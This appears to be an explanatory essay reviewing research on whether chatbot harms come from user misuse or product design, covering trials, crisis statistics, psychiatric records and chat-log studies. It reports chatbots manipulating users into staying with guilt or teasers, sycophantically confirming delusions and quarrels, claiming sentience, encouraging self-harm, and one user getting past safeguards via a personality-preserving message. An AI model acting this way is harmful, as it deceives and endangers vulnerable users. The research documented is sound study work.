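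What Meta has said about its characters doesn't show how OpenAI trains ChatGPT, which most people use for other reasons. Public evidence suggests that OpenAI has used approval as a reward signal, included return visits in a release test and treated daily users as a business target. It does not show that OpenAI has ever rewarded the model for making conversations longer.

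## What experiments on people show when the chatbot's design is changed

How companies train chatbots matters to this dispute only if the training affects users. Comparing the users of different chatbots can't show whether it does, because people choose which chatbot to use. If users of a flirtatious companion app are lonelier than users of a coding assistant, the app may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have been more likely to download it.

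Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose 300 of 2,000 volunteers are lonely, and researchers toss a coin to assign each volunteer to one of two chatbots. Each group will include about 150 lonely people, and the groups will also be similar in other ways, including ones nobody thought to measure. If one group is lonelier a month later, by more than chance would explain, the difference between the chatbots caused it. Some volunteers may misuse the chatbots, but both groups start out about equally inclined to, so researchers can measure the design's effect without first defining misuse.

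### Setting the dose

The most thorough experiment of this kind is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They wanted to vary relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a personal bond through, for example, claimed feelings, self-disclosure and signs of personal interest. If they did this by writing "be warm" in the system prompt, a participant could undo it by asking the chatbot to talk differently. When the researchers simulated such requests, the scores of prompted chatbots fell by about four points on a ten-point scale.

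They used a steering vector instead. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, each of which transforms them. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at one of these layers. To find theirs, Kirk and colleagues collected about 16,000 examples that paired a reply seeking a relationship with a reply avoiding one. They then adjusted the vector until adding it made the first kind of reply more likely and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. The dose is a multiplier, λ:

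steered numbers = original numbers + λ × vector

If one of the model's numbers is 3.0 and the matching number in the vector is 0.4, a λ of 1 raises the model's number to 3.4, a λ of 0.5 raises it to 3.2 and a λ of −1 lowers it to 2.6. At a λ of 0, the model behaves as usual. When simulated users asked a strongly steered model to change its manner, its score moved by less than a quarter of a point.

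In a preliminary study, 297 people found that higher doses made the chatbot seem warmer and more human without making it less coherent. But the model's average score on tests of sycophancy also rose from 37% to 89% as the dose, λ, increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than the main trial used. The friendlier chatbots in the trial were therefore also more sycophantic, so the trial can't show how much of an effect comes from friendliness alone.

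For the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults who matched the population in age, gender and race. They assigned each person a version of Llama, Meta's openly available model, set to one of five doses from −1 to 1. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single session and took another survey about a month later. About nine in ten people finished each trial, and dropouts in the longer one were spread evenly across the chatbot versions.

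### Liking it less and missing it more

After the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking chatbots (those with a positive dose) 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Participants never found the relationship-seeking chatbots noticeably more helpful.

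Companies train chatbots on ratings from people who usually judge single answers or short exchanges. A friendly chatbot has its biggest advantage in these short interactions, so the ratings will overstate how much people want warmth in the long run. A company that trains on them could make its chatbot too friendly without planning to make users dependent, which fits the middle version of the design view.

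Attachment moved in the opposite direction. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". People with relationship-seeking chatbots scored about 6 points higher out of 100. Sadness grew over the month in every group, slightly faster in theirs. Most of the increase came in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the chatbot. Yet people felt less and less understood by the chatbot. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern from addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they enjoy less. The comparison is suggestive, but the 6-point difference is modest, and people also feel a little sad when other things they enjoy end, such as a television series.

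Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a λ of 0.5 and were lower at the friendlier setting of 1, possibly because the chatbot's claims of feelings and experiences became off-putting. A company that tested only a cold version and an extremely warm one might therefore wrongly conclude that warmth hardly matters. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were becoming more relationship-seeking. The median 2025 model matched a λ of 0.28, roughly midway between the unsteered Llama and the setting with the largest effects.

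These measures all rely on self-reports, so the researchers also tested behaviour. At the end of the month, they told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye spent extra time for no extra money. Even so, 44% said goodbye, and they had reported far more sadness than those who left at once.

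However, relationship-seeking chatbots did not get significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. (Of the people who did, 15.8% felt worse about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 3.5% or less for every other version.) So the behavioural test gives little support to the main comparison. Some of the goodbyes may have been politeness. The odds of a goodbye were twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests politeness wasn't the only reason, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the longer or shorter trial.

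Participants answered standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, wellbeing and social contact before and after the month. Relationship-seeking made no discernible difference to their answers, which may be the most important result. For emotional health, the estimated effect was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way (a standard deviation is a measure of how much people differ from one another). A margin this narrow leaves room only for very small average effects. The result is evidence against both the view of some critics that friendly chatbots make ordinary people miserable within weeks and the defense by some companies that warmth provides emotional support. People felt slightly better just after talking to a friendly chatbot but were no healthier at the end of the month.

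### Use and design in the same experiment

Kirk and colleagues also randomised the topic of conversation, which users normally choose. Half the participants talked about personal matters such as health and relationships, and half debated government policy. This makes it possible to compare the effects of a choice companies make with those of a choice users make, in the same people and on the same scales.

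| Outcome, on a 100-point scale | Effect of a relationship-seeking chatbot | Effect of emotional topics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling understood by the chatbot | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.5 |

The chatbot's manner did more than the topic of conversation to make people feel understood, while the topic did more to make them rely on the chatbot. So neither the design view nor the misuse view fully explains these outcomes. Talking about personal matters is the kind of use companies have in mind when they say that ChatGPT was not built to be a therapist, though it is not strictly misuse.

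The researchers also looked for people who came to miss the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern they call dependency, and found it in 23% of people. A friendly, relationship-seeking chatbot raised that share by about 4.3 percentage points compared with a cold one, or one extra person in every 23. Emotional topics raised it by about the same amount, and the two together raised it by about 9 points, or one in every 11. That is close to the sum of the separate effects, so there is little sign here that design and use amplify each other's effects, as they could in a crisis. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern, since people could qualify through slight changes in their ratings.

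Discussing emotional topics left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing political ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. This is probably because the political conversations helped, rather than because the emotional ones did harm. People who debated policy for a month were somewhat better off afterwards than people who had a single session, while those who discussed their feelings for a month were about the same. However, this again compares two trials, and the researchers did not randomise people between them.

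Memory, the third thing they varied, had little or no effect on most outcomes in this trial, even though participants clearly noticed it. It moved people's view of the chatbot 3 points from "tool" towards "friend", while relationship-seeking moved it more than 14. People even got the impression that friendly chatbots with no memory remembered them. This is some evidence against the emphasis on memory in the case of Adam Raine, whose parents include ChatGPT's lasting memory among the features they blame for his death. However, the trial's chatbot had only a few weeks of short conversations to remember, while Raine had confided in ChatGPT for months.

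### Why both sides cite the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a similar trial on ChatGPT, following 981 people for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They assigned some people to type to ChatGPT and others to talk with a version that had either a neutral or a more engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal subjects, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. In the revised version of the paper, none of the assigned conditions had a significant effect, but people who chose to use ChatGPT more did worse, whichever version they had.

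*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) also reports OpenAI data from outside the trial, drawn from automated classification of more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. A small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional exchanges, and very heavy use was again associated with signs of dependence.

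These results do not establish whether the harms come from misuse or from design, though both sides can cite them accurately. Defenders of the misuse view can say that the way people used the chatbot made a difference and its design did not. The heaviest users fared worst, however, and critics can say that heavy use is what companies want.

Fang and colleagues assigned each participant a voice but let them choose how long to talk. Someone having a terrible month may talk to ChatGPT more because of it. People who were lonely at the start of the trial also tended to do worse by the end. So heavy use could be a cause of distress, a symptom of it or both. To find out which, researchers would have to randomise how much people use the chatbot, for instance by giving half the participants a daily time limit.

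The defender's conclusion fails for a different reason, which is that the trial compared only versions of ChatGPT, with broadly the same training behind them. It could not measure the effect of anything those versions had in common. Kirk and colleagues varied the chatbot's behaviour much more widely, which may be why they found effects on attachment and this trial did not.

The trial also shows how easily an analysis can lose the benefit of random assignment. Phang and colleagues report that people who used voice had better emotional wellbeing once the researchers adjusted for how long they talked. But people chose how long to talk after being assigned to voice or text, and the voice may have influenced that choice. Suppose a pleasant voice keeps cheerful people talking for 20 minutes, while only lonely people type for that long. Comparing people who spent 20 minutes with the chatbot would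 then mean comparing cheerful voice users with lonely text users, and voice would appear to improve wellbeing even if it had no effect.

### Getting people to stay

The critics argue that design makes people use a chatbot more, and that heavier use harms them. The OpenAI and MIT trial does not settle the second claim, but there is experimental evidence for the first.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o pose as a user 200 times on each of six popular apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies tried to hold the user back with guilt, pleading, teasers or similar tactics. The rate ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz.

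The sixth app, Flourish, never used these tactics, so companies can evidently build a companion that lets people leave. Flourish is a wellbeing app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to consider more than profit. The audit does not show that the companies behind the other five apps planned to make leaving harder. On several of those apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend may try to stop users from leaving even if the company gave no instruction to keep them online.

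To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie either wished them well or replied with one of five manipulative messages taken from the audit. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes. All five messages kept people longer, and the most effective was also the mildest: "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." The paper reports that engagement increased by up to 14 times. On average, people who got this message sent 3.6 messages after saying goodbye and stayed for 98 seconds, while those who got a polite farewell sent 0.2 and stayed for 16 seconds.

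Questionnaire answers suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the teaser and out of anger after the more aggressive replies, such as one in which Jessie grabbed the user's arm, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three quarters of the people repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were simply being polite, including one who assured Jessie, "You have been more than enough".

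So part of the extra engagement came from people trying to end the conversation, and a company would be wrong to count it as a sign of satisfaction. The experiment was also somewhat artificial because participants said goodbye when the researchers told them to. Someone who has to catch a bus might be harder to keep in the conversation than someone with nothing else to do until the study ends.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the teaser worked as well after 5 minutes of chat as after 15. If that holds more widely, a chatbot can delay people without first forming a bond with them, even if they aren't lonely or infatuated.

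Companies have some reason to avoid the cruder tactics. De Freitas and colleagues showed the exchanges to 1,137 other people and asked whether they would stop using such an app, with higher scores meaning they were more likely to stop. The pleading message ("I exist solely for you, remember?") scored 70 out of 100, a neutral goodbye 46, and the teaser 43. The teaser works best and doesn't seem to make people more likely to quit than a neutral goodbye does, so market pressure won't necessarily remove it. It is also the tactic most like the teasers that researchers at the Center for Democracy and Technology found at the end of ChatGPT's answers.

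An extra minute and a half does little harm, and no one has shown experimentally that many such minutes add up to dependence. The experiments do support the critics on a narrower point, that a few words from the chatbot can keep people in a conversation they are trying to end. When this happens, the company can't fairly call the extra use the user's own choice.

### Advice that takes the user's side

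Sycophancy could do harm more directly, by changing what people believe and how they treat each other. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how common it is. Eleven leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They selected only posts where forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

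The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. All three experiments used a seven-point scale to measure how much people felt they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or make amends.

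| Effect of sycophancy | Imagined quarrel, tone also varied | Imagined quarrel, stated source also varied | Real quarrel, live chat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smallest in the live chat, which is most like real life. People presumably hold firmer views about their own quarrels than about ones they have just read. The 10% reduction in willingness to make amends is about half a point on the scale, but a single conversation produced it, and many people now ask chatbots for this kind of advice repeatedly. In letters to the other person in the quarrel, 75% of participants who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattery.

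The first two experiments help answer questions that Kirk and colleagues' trial leaves open. In one, Cheng and colleagues varied both the content of the chatbot's replies and their tone, which was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. Agreement made a large difference to people's judgments, but tone made no significant difference. A chatbot that kept agreeing with people would therefore probably still mislead them about their quarrels, even if it sounded colder.

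In the other experiment, some participants believed that a person had written the reply and others believed that an AI had. Those who believed it was an AI trusted the writer less but were swayed just as much. The result gives companies little reason to think that telling users "this is an AI" will make them harder to sway.

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better and said they were about 13% more likely to come back to whoever gave them. After the GPT-4o update, it was unclear whether flattery or some other improvement had brought users back. These experiments help answer that question because the researchers varied the flattery separately, although they measured only what people said they would do.

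The effects appeared across personalities, ages and levels of familiarity with AI, and Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. This counts against explaining such effects purely by the weakness of a few users. But the effects they measured were mild, and they don't show that almost anyone could be talked into a delusion.

How much harm the live-chat result shows is also debatable. A crowd had judged the user to be at fault in the Reddit quarrels, but nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Some participants must have been in the right, and a chatbot that urged them to apologise gave them the worse advice.

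### Compared with what?

Ben Tappin objects more broadly, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), that to find out whether sycophantic chatbots harm society, we have to compare them with whatever people would otherwise have used. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of users with one that disapproved, and in one experiment they instructed the second to answer as someone who "views the user's actions as unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Few people have an adviser like that. Without a chatbot, most would talk to a spouse or a friend, who might well take their side even more readily than ChatGPT does. The finding that models affirm users 49% more often than humans has the same weakness, because the humans were Reddit users and advice columnists.

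Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral chatbot for comparison. This was hard to avoid because, they explain, people often took "neutral" replies as approval. Without that comparison, their experiments can't show whether flattery made people surer of themselves, criticism made them less sure, or both.

Tappin's examples show how much a chatbot's apparent benefit can depend on what it is compared with. In one set of experiments on loneliness, 15 minutes with a chatbot helped people about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with their thoughts did not help. A trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts had trained for mental health treatment, found large benefits over four weeks, but the comparison group was on a waiting list, and being told to wait for treatment may itself make people feel worse.

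Another study was less favourable to chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks either texting a randomly chosen fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend" or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

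Tappin is right that these trials can't show whether chatbots are good or bad for people overall, but the misuse and design views disagree about a slightly different question. When the Raines say that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT differently, the relevant comparison is between the ChatGPT their son used and a safer one that OpenAI could have released instead. Tappin himself says that different comparisons suit different goals, and that Cheng and colleagues' study is well designed to measure the effect of more or less sycophancy.

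His objection still applies in a weaker form. The alternative design should be one that a company might sell, and nobody would sell a chatbot that always condemns its users. A better test would compare today's chatbots with a candid one that takes the user's side when the user deserves it. Kirk and colleagues' headline figures have a similar limitation, since they compare friendly chatbots with deliberately cold ones. A company is more likely to choose between slightly more and slightly less warmth, which probably makes less difference to users.

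### What no trial has measured

These experiments measured attitudes, feelings, intentions and a few small acts, such as saying goodbye, in volunteers who knew they were being studied. None measured psychosis or suicide. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, which people pressed only for technical problems, and sent them educational material every week. They recruited only adults, who talked to the chatbot for minutes a day, whereas Raine was 16 and, by his family's account, used ChatGPT for hours a day.

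Severe harm to a few users can also leave the average almost unchanged. Suppose a friendly chatbot made one user in a thousand severely ill, lowering that person's emotional health by three standard deviations. The group's average would fall by only 0.003 standard deviations, far too little to notice with a margin of error of 0.05. Kirk and colleagues' finding of no effect on health is therefore good evidence about typical users, but it is almost no help in judging the risk of rare crises, which only a far larger trial could detect.

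Larger trials wouldn't solve the whole problem, because the people whose reactions matter most here are already suicidal or losing touch with reality, and researchers can't ethically give them a chatbot they suspect of making things worse. The trials show that a chatbot's design can make users more attached to it, delay them when they want to leave a conversation, and make them surer that they are right. Researchers have to infer whether any of these effects push someone already in danger into a crisis from what has happened to users outside the laboratory.

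## Who is harmed, how often, and how they were using the chatbot

If misuse explains the harm from chatbots, the victims should mostly be people who broke the rules or were already ill. Harm caused by design should also affect users with no history of illness who opened the chatbot for something mundane and gradually came to harm.

Illness among the victims is weak evidence about whether the design is at fault, because a badly designed chatbot would presumably hurt vulnerable people most. Cases of harm to healthy people who broke no rules are more informative, and there could be many of them even if each healthy person faces only a small risk. In the invented example earlier, vulnerable users of the risky design were 25 times as likely to be harmed as its other users, but 190 of the 440 people harmed were not vulnerable, because most users weren't.

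Discussing mental health with a general chatbot is common enough to be foreseeable. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of patients at a German clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of people did so.

### How many users show signs of a crisis

The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), which estimates the percentage of ChatGPT's active users who show possible signs of three problems in a given week. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and has since passed a billion, so the table converts the percentages into numbers of people for both totals.

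| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million | Out of 1 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

The last column assumes that the percentages have stayed the same, but OpenAI warned that they might change materially. Adding up the rows would count some people twice, because a user can show more than one sign. The yearly total is even less certain. For signs of psychosis or mania, it would be 560,000 if the same people showed them every week and about 29 million if different people did each week.

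ChatGPT did not necessarily harm any of these people. A hospital has far more sick people in it than a supermarket does, but most of them were sick before they arrived. To find out how many people ChatGPT harmed, researchers would need to know how many of these people would have been in crisis without it, or with a safer version. Talking to it probably left some of them better off.

Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception. It is the closest of the three to an effect of the product, since people can't form it without using ChatGPT. But attachment isn't always harmful, and OpenAI counted only potential signs of it.

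Rare problems are also hard to count. Suppose 100 users in a million are in crisis, and the company's software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It would flag about 1,000 people who are not in crisis, so more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch enough real cases.

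The software may also miss some of the people this dispute is about. OpenAI treats isolated delusions as a less severe sign than psychosis or mania, so someone who calmly believes that he and ChatGPT have discovered a new branch of mathematics might not be counted in the 0.07%.

### How often the chatbot goes along with it

A chatbot's replies are more relevant to the dispute than the number of distressed users, because a company can change the replies. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for conversations that could lead people to form false beliefs, make moral judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. To protect users' privacy, one Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations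 and another rated the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe".

About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. In roughly 720 conversations (0.048%), the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. The researchers think the true figure is higher, because people can be misled without showing it in the same chat.

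About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. That is more than four times as many as had a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality. So even if every conversation with that risk involved a severely vulnerable person, at least three quarters of Claude's conversations with such people would not have had it. This is another reason not to count everyone in distress as harmed.

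In the most common pattern, users asked for validation, Claude gave it, and users built on what it had said. In one group of conversations, people who suspected a conspiracy against them asked "am I crazy?" and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED". Most conversations of this kind escalated, and users rarely tested their beliefs against reality. The pattern supports both the misuse view and the design view, because a company can fairly say that these users wanted agreement, but its chatbot didn't have to provide it.

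The screening removed conversations in which users showed malicious intent, so none of this depended on malicious use. The misuse view predicts that illness matters, and conversations did carry at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems more often when the user seemed more vulnerable. But about 8% of ordinary conversations about relationships and lifestyle also carried this risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Much of this was milder than a delusion. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and told Claude "it wasn't me".

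People who had acted on false beliefs mostly went on believing them. The people with the more serious problem may therefore be the least likely to complain, which would bias any study that relies on complaints. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, the ones with at least a moderate risk received more thumbs-up ratings than average, which is further evidence against training on such ratings.

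The percentages are approximate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a severe case rated as moderate would still pass. About 40% of the conversations were about software development, which carries little risk, so the rates could be higher for a chatbot that people mostly use for companionship.

### What psychiatric records show

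Medical records can help show whether people were ill before they used a chatbot. In 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. His group later searched notes from September 2022 to June 2025 on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in one Danish region for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", including misspellings. The notes of only 126 patients mentioned chatbots.

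The researchers judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely. The 38 patients make up 0.07% of the psychiatric patients in the search, which covered nearly three years. OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania is also 0.07%, but the match is a coincidence because that figure is a share of ChatGPT's users in a single week.

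Østergaard calls these cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*, because the search could find only what staff had written down. That is plausible, since nobody systematically asked patients about chatbots. He also thinks chatbot mentions rose over time partly because staff had become more aware of the technology, and he accepts that the study doesn't prove causation. The study also can't test whether chatbots harm healthy people, because everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient.

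Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Among 215,712 patients, they found 28 whose psychosis had apparently worsened through chatbot use, or about one in 7,700. They compared these patients with 17 others with psychotic disorders whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes.

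Most of the 28 had a psychiatric history. Twenty-five had taken psychiatric medication, and 16 had spent time in a psychiatric hospital. But 17 of the 28, or 61%, were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 people in the neutral group. Saying that these patients were already ill is therefore true but somewhat misleading. However, doctors may look harder for a trigger in a first episode than in a later one, which would make them more likely to write about a chatbot.

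The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases and had brought on new symptoms in previously healthy people in only three. This supports the misuse view's emphasis on vulnerability, although the records would not include a healthy person who became deluded and recovered at home.

Bergson and colleagues say their rate agrees with OpenAI's estimates, but the comparison means little for the same reason as in the Danish study. They note that 24 of the 28 cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, a model known for flattery. Many more people were using chatbots by then, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o was to blame.

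In the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, doctors thought the chatbot had interacted with other factors to make a patient's condition worse, but did not consider it the primary cause of the psychosis.

### The chats of 19 people who reported harm

Doctors' notes rarely include patients' conversations with chatbots. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) obtained the chat logs of 19 people who had reported, or whose families had reported, psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, most from conversations with GPT-4o. Some participants had answered a survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, which supports people who say AI has harmed them emotionally.

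The researchers read samples of the chats and wrote 28 labels, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". They then used one of Google's Gemini models to label each message. When they checked 560 of the model's decisions, it agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. They also checked all 81 messages it had flagged for suicidal thoughts, rejecting 12, and all 133 it had flagged for violent thoughts, rejecting 51.

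The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, though the researchers' definition included summarising what the user had just said, which a polite assistant might do anyway. More worryingly, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5% of messages, and claimed or implied sentience in 21.2%. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in only 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. One participant died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

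Many of these people seem to have started with ordinary requests. One asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another was writing a screenplay and fell in love with a character in it. A third brainstormed inventions, and the chatbot encouraged an idea about hair as a "Consciousness Antenna". One user also tried to get around the chatbot's safeguards by asking it for a message that would preserve its personality. The chatbot wrote the message, much as ChatGPT allegedly supplied Adam Raine's "story" pretext.

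Users didn't always lead these conversations. One user presented articles as evidence that the chatbot wasn't sentient, and the chatbot dismissed the articles. It also convinced the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others "have worked very hard to suppress". This is hard to call misuse in any sense, since the user was sensibly checking the idea against evidence.

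Clinicians describe a similar drift. According to *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a minority of users move towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and there is rarely a single tipping point.

However, the 19 logs can't show how common any of this is, because Moore and colleagues included only logs with evidence of delusions. They had no chats from unharmed users for comparison and few details of participants' medical histories. Allan Brooks, who is suing OpenAI, helped connect them with participants, though OpenAI supported the project with a gift. The logs are good evidence of how chatbots can behave with people who become deluded, but they don't show whether chatbots behave differently with everyone else.

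### Why declarations of love go with longer chats

Moore and colleagues also found that after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Conversations also tended to continue longer after a chatbot claimed to be sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

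This could be evidence that chatbots use affection to keep people talking. The order of events fits, because the researchers counted only the messages that came afterwards. But a user who has settled in for a long evening with a chatbot may be more likely to say "I love you" and would have kept chatting anyway. Loneliness could also cause both the declaration and the long conversation, or the user may be role-playing a romantic story that takes many messages to tell.

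The researchers adjusted for how far into the conversation each message came, but that doesn't rule out any of these explanations. They acknowledge that such messages could either promote excessive use or result from it. The same uncertainty applies to the finding that the heaviest users did worst in the OpenAI and MIT trial, and to the link between problematic chatbot use and mental health symptoms in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, which covers 119 articles.

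Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that returns their declarations of love or to one that kindly declines to. De Freitas and colleagues have already shown that a chatbot's words can delay people who are trying to leave, so affection may delay them too.

### Newspaper cases and Reddit posts

Journalists have found cases that researchers might miss. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found almost 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The users in their article include a young mother who believed she could talk to spirits, an accountant who was told by ChatGPT that he was living in a computer simulation, and a corporate recruiter who thought he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

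Reporters are more likely to hear about dramatic cases than about someone who believed for a weekend that the world was a simulation and then went back to work. They are also more likely to hear from people who already blame the chatbot. So the cases show that such crises happen, but not how often. Dividing 50 cases by 800 million users gives a rate of one in 16 million, which is clearly far too low, given that Bergson and colleagues found 28 cases at one medical centre.

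Having an ordinary job also doesn't prove that someone was healthy. Sam Altman has said that serious problems can arise for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". But mental health professionals told the Times that people prone to delusional thinking were among the most vulnerable, and studies suggest they could make up 5% to 15% of the population. That would be 40 to 120 million of ChatGPT's 800 million users. Most of them evidently don't have a crisis in any given week, but a group that large is a normal part of a chatbot's user base.

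Reddit has many more reports of harm, though researchers can verify few of them. Noshin and Sultana (2026), in *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. They estimate that 2.56% of the discussion was about delusions and 1.4% was about addiction. These percentages are not rates of harm among users, because the researchers collected only posts that matched search terms related to sycophancy. They then estimated the percentages by looking for other words in the results, so a comment mocking the idea of chatbot delusions could count toward the 2.56%.

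Some of the most alarming accounts are second-hand. One person described a friend with existing mental health problems who became psychotic after months of using ChatGPT. Another was "nearly certain" that a cousin's former partner was getting legal advice from a chatbot, but this was little more than a guess. A milder, first-hand account may be more useful. A user told ChatGPT about a conflict with a colleague, and it agreed with every suspicion and praised the user's bravery. The user later realised they had read too much into the situation and didn't act on the advice. Nobody knows how common such near misses are, because they don't reach hospitals or newspapers.

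*Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2026) analyses 318 posts by people who gave their age as 13 to 17 and used Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. Many had started using it for emotional support or because they enjoyed making up stories. Some then lost sleep, did worse at school or grew apart from friends and family, and some tried to quit and relapsed.

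The researchers had searched for words such as "addict" and phrases such as "I can't live without", so they were bound to find people who felt dependent. Their search would have missed teenagers who used the app happily for a month and then got bored. But the users they found are hard to dismiss as rule-breakers, because Character.AI's terms at the time allowed anyone aged 13 or over to use it, or 16 or over in the EU, and the app was meant for making up stories with its characters.

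## Whether different chatbots treat the same user differently

People who come to harm differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell what the chatbot contributed, so researchers can send the same messages to two chatbots and compare the replies. If one chatbot tells a frightened user to see a doctor and the other congratulates him on making a discovery, the user's behavior can't explain the difference.

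This reasoning explains only why the two replies differ, and the man's message may still have been necessary to produce the bad one. Chatbots also choose words partly at random, so researchers need many replies to distinguish a difference between products from chance. Real users also don't follow a script. Someone who badly wants a particular answer may rephrase his question until the stricter chatbot provides it, so the two products may differ less for him than a test suggests.

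### An audit of delusional conversations

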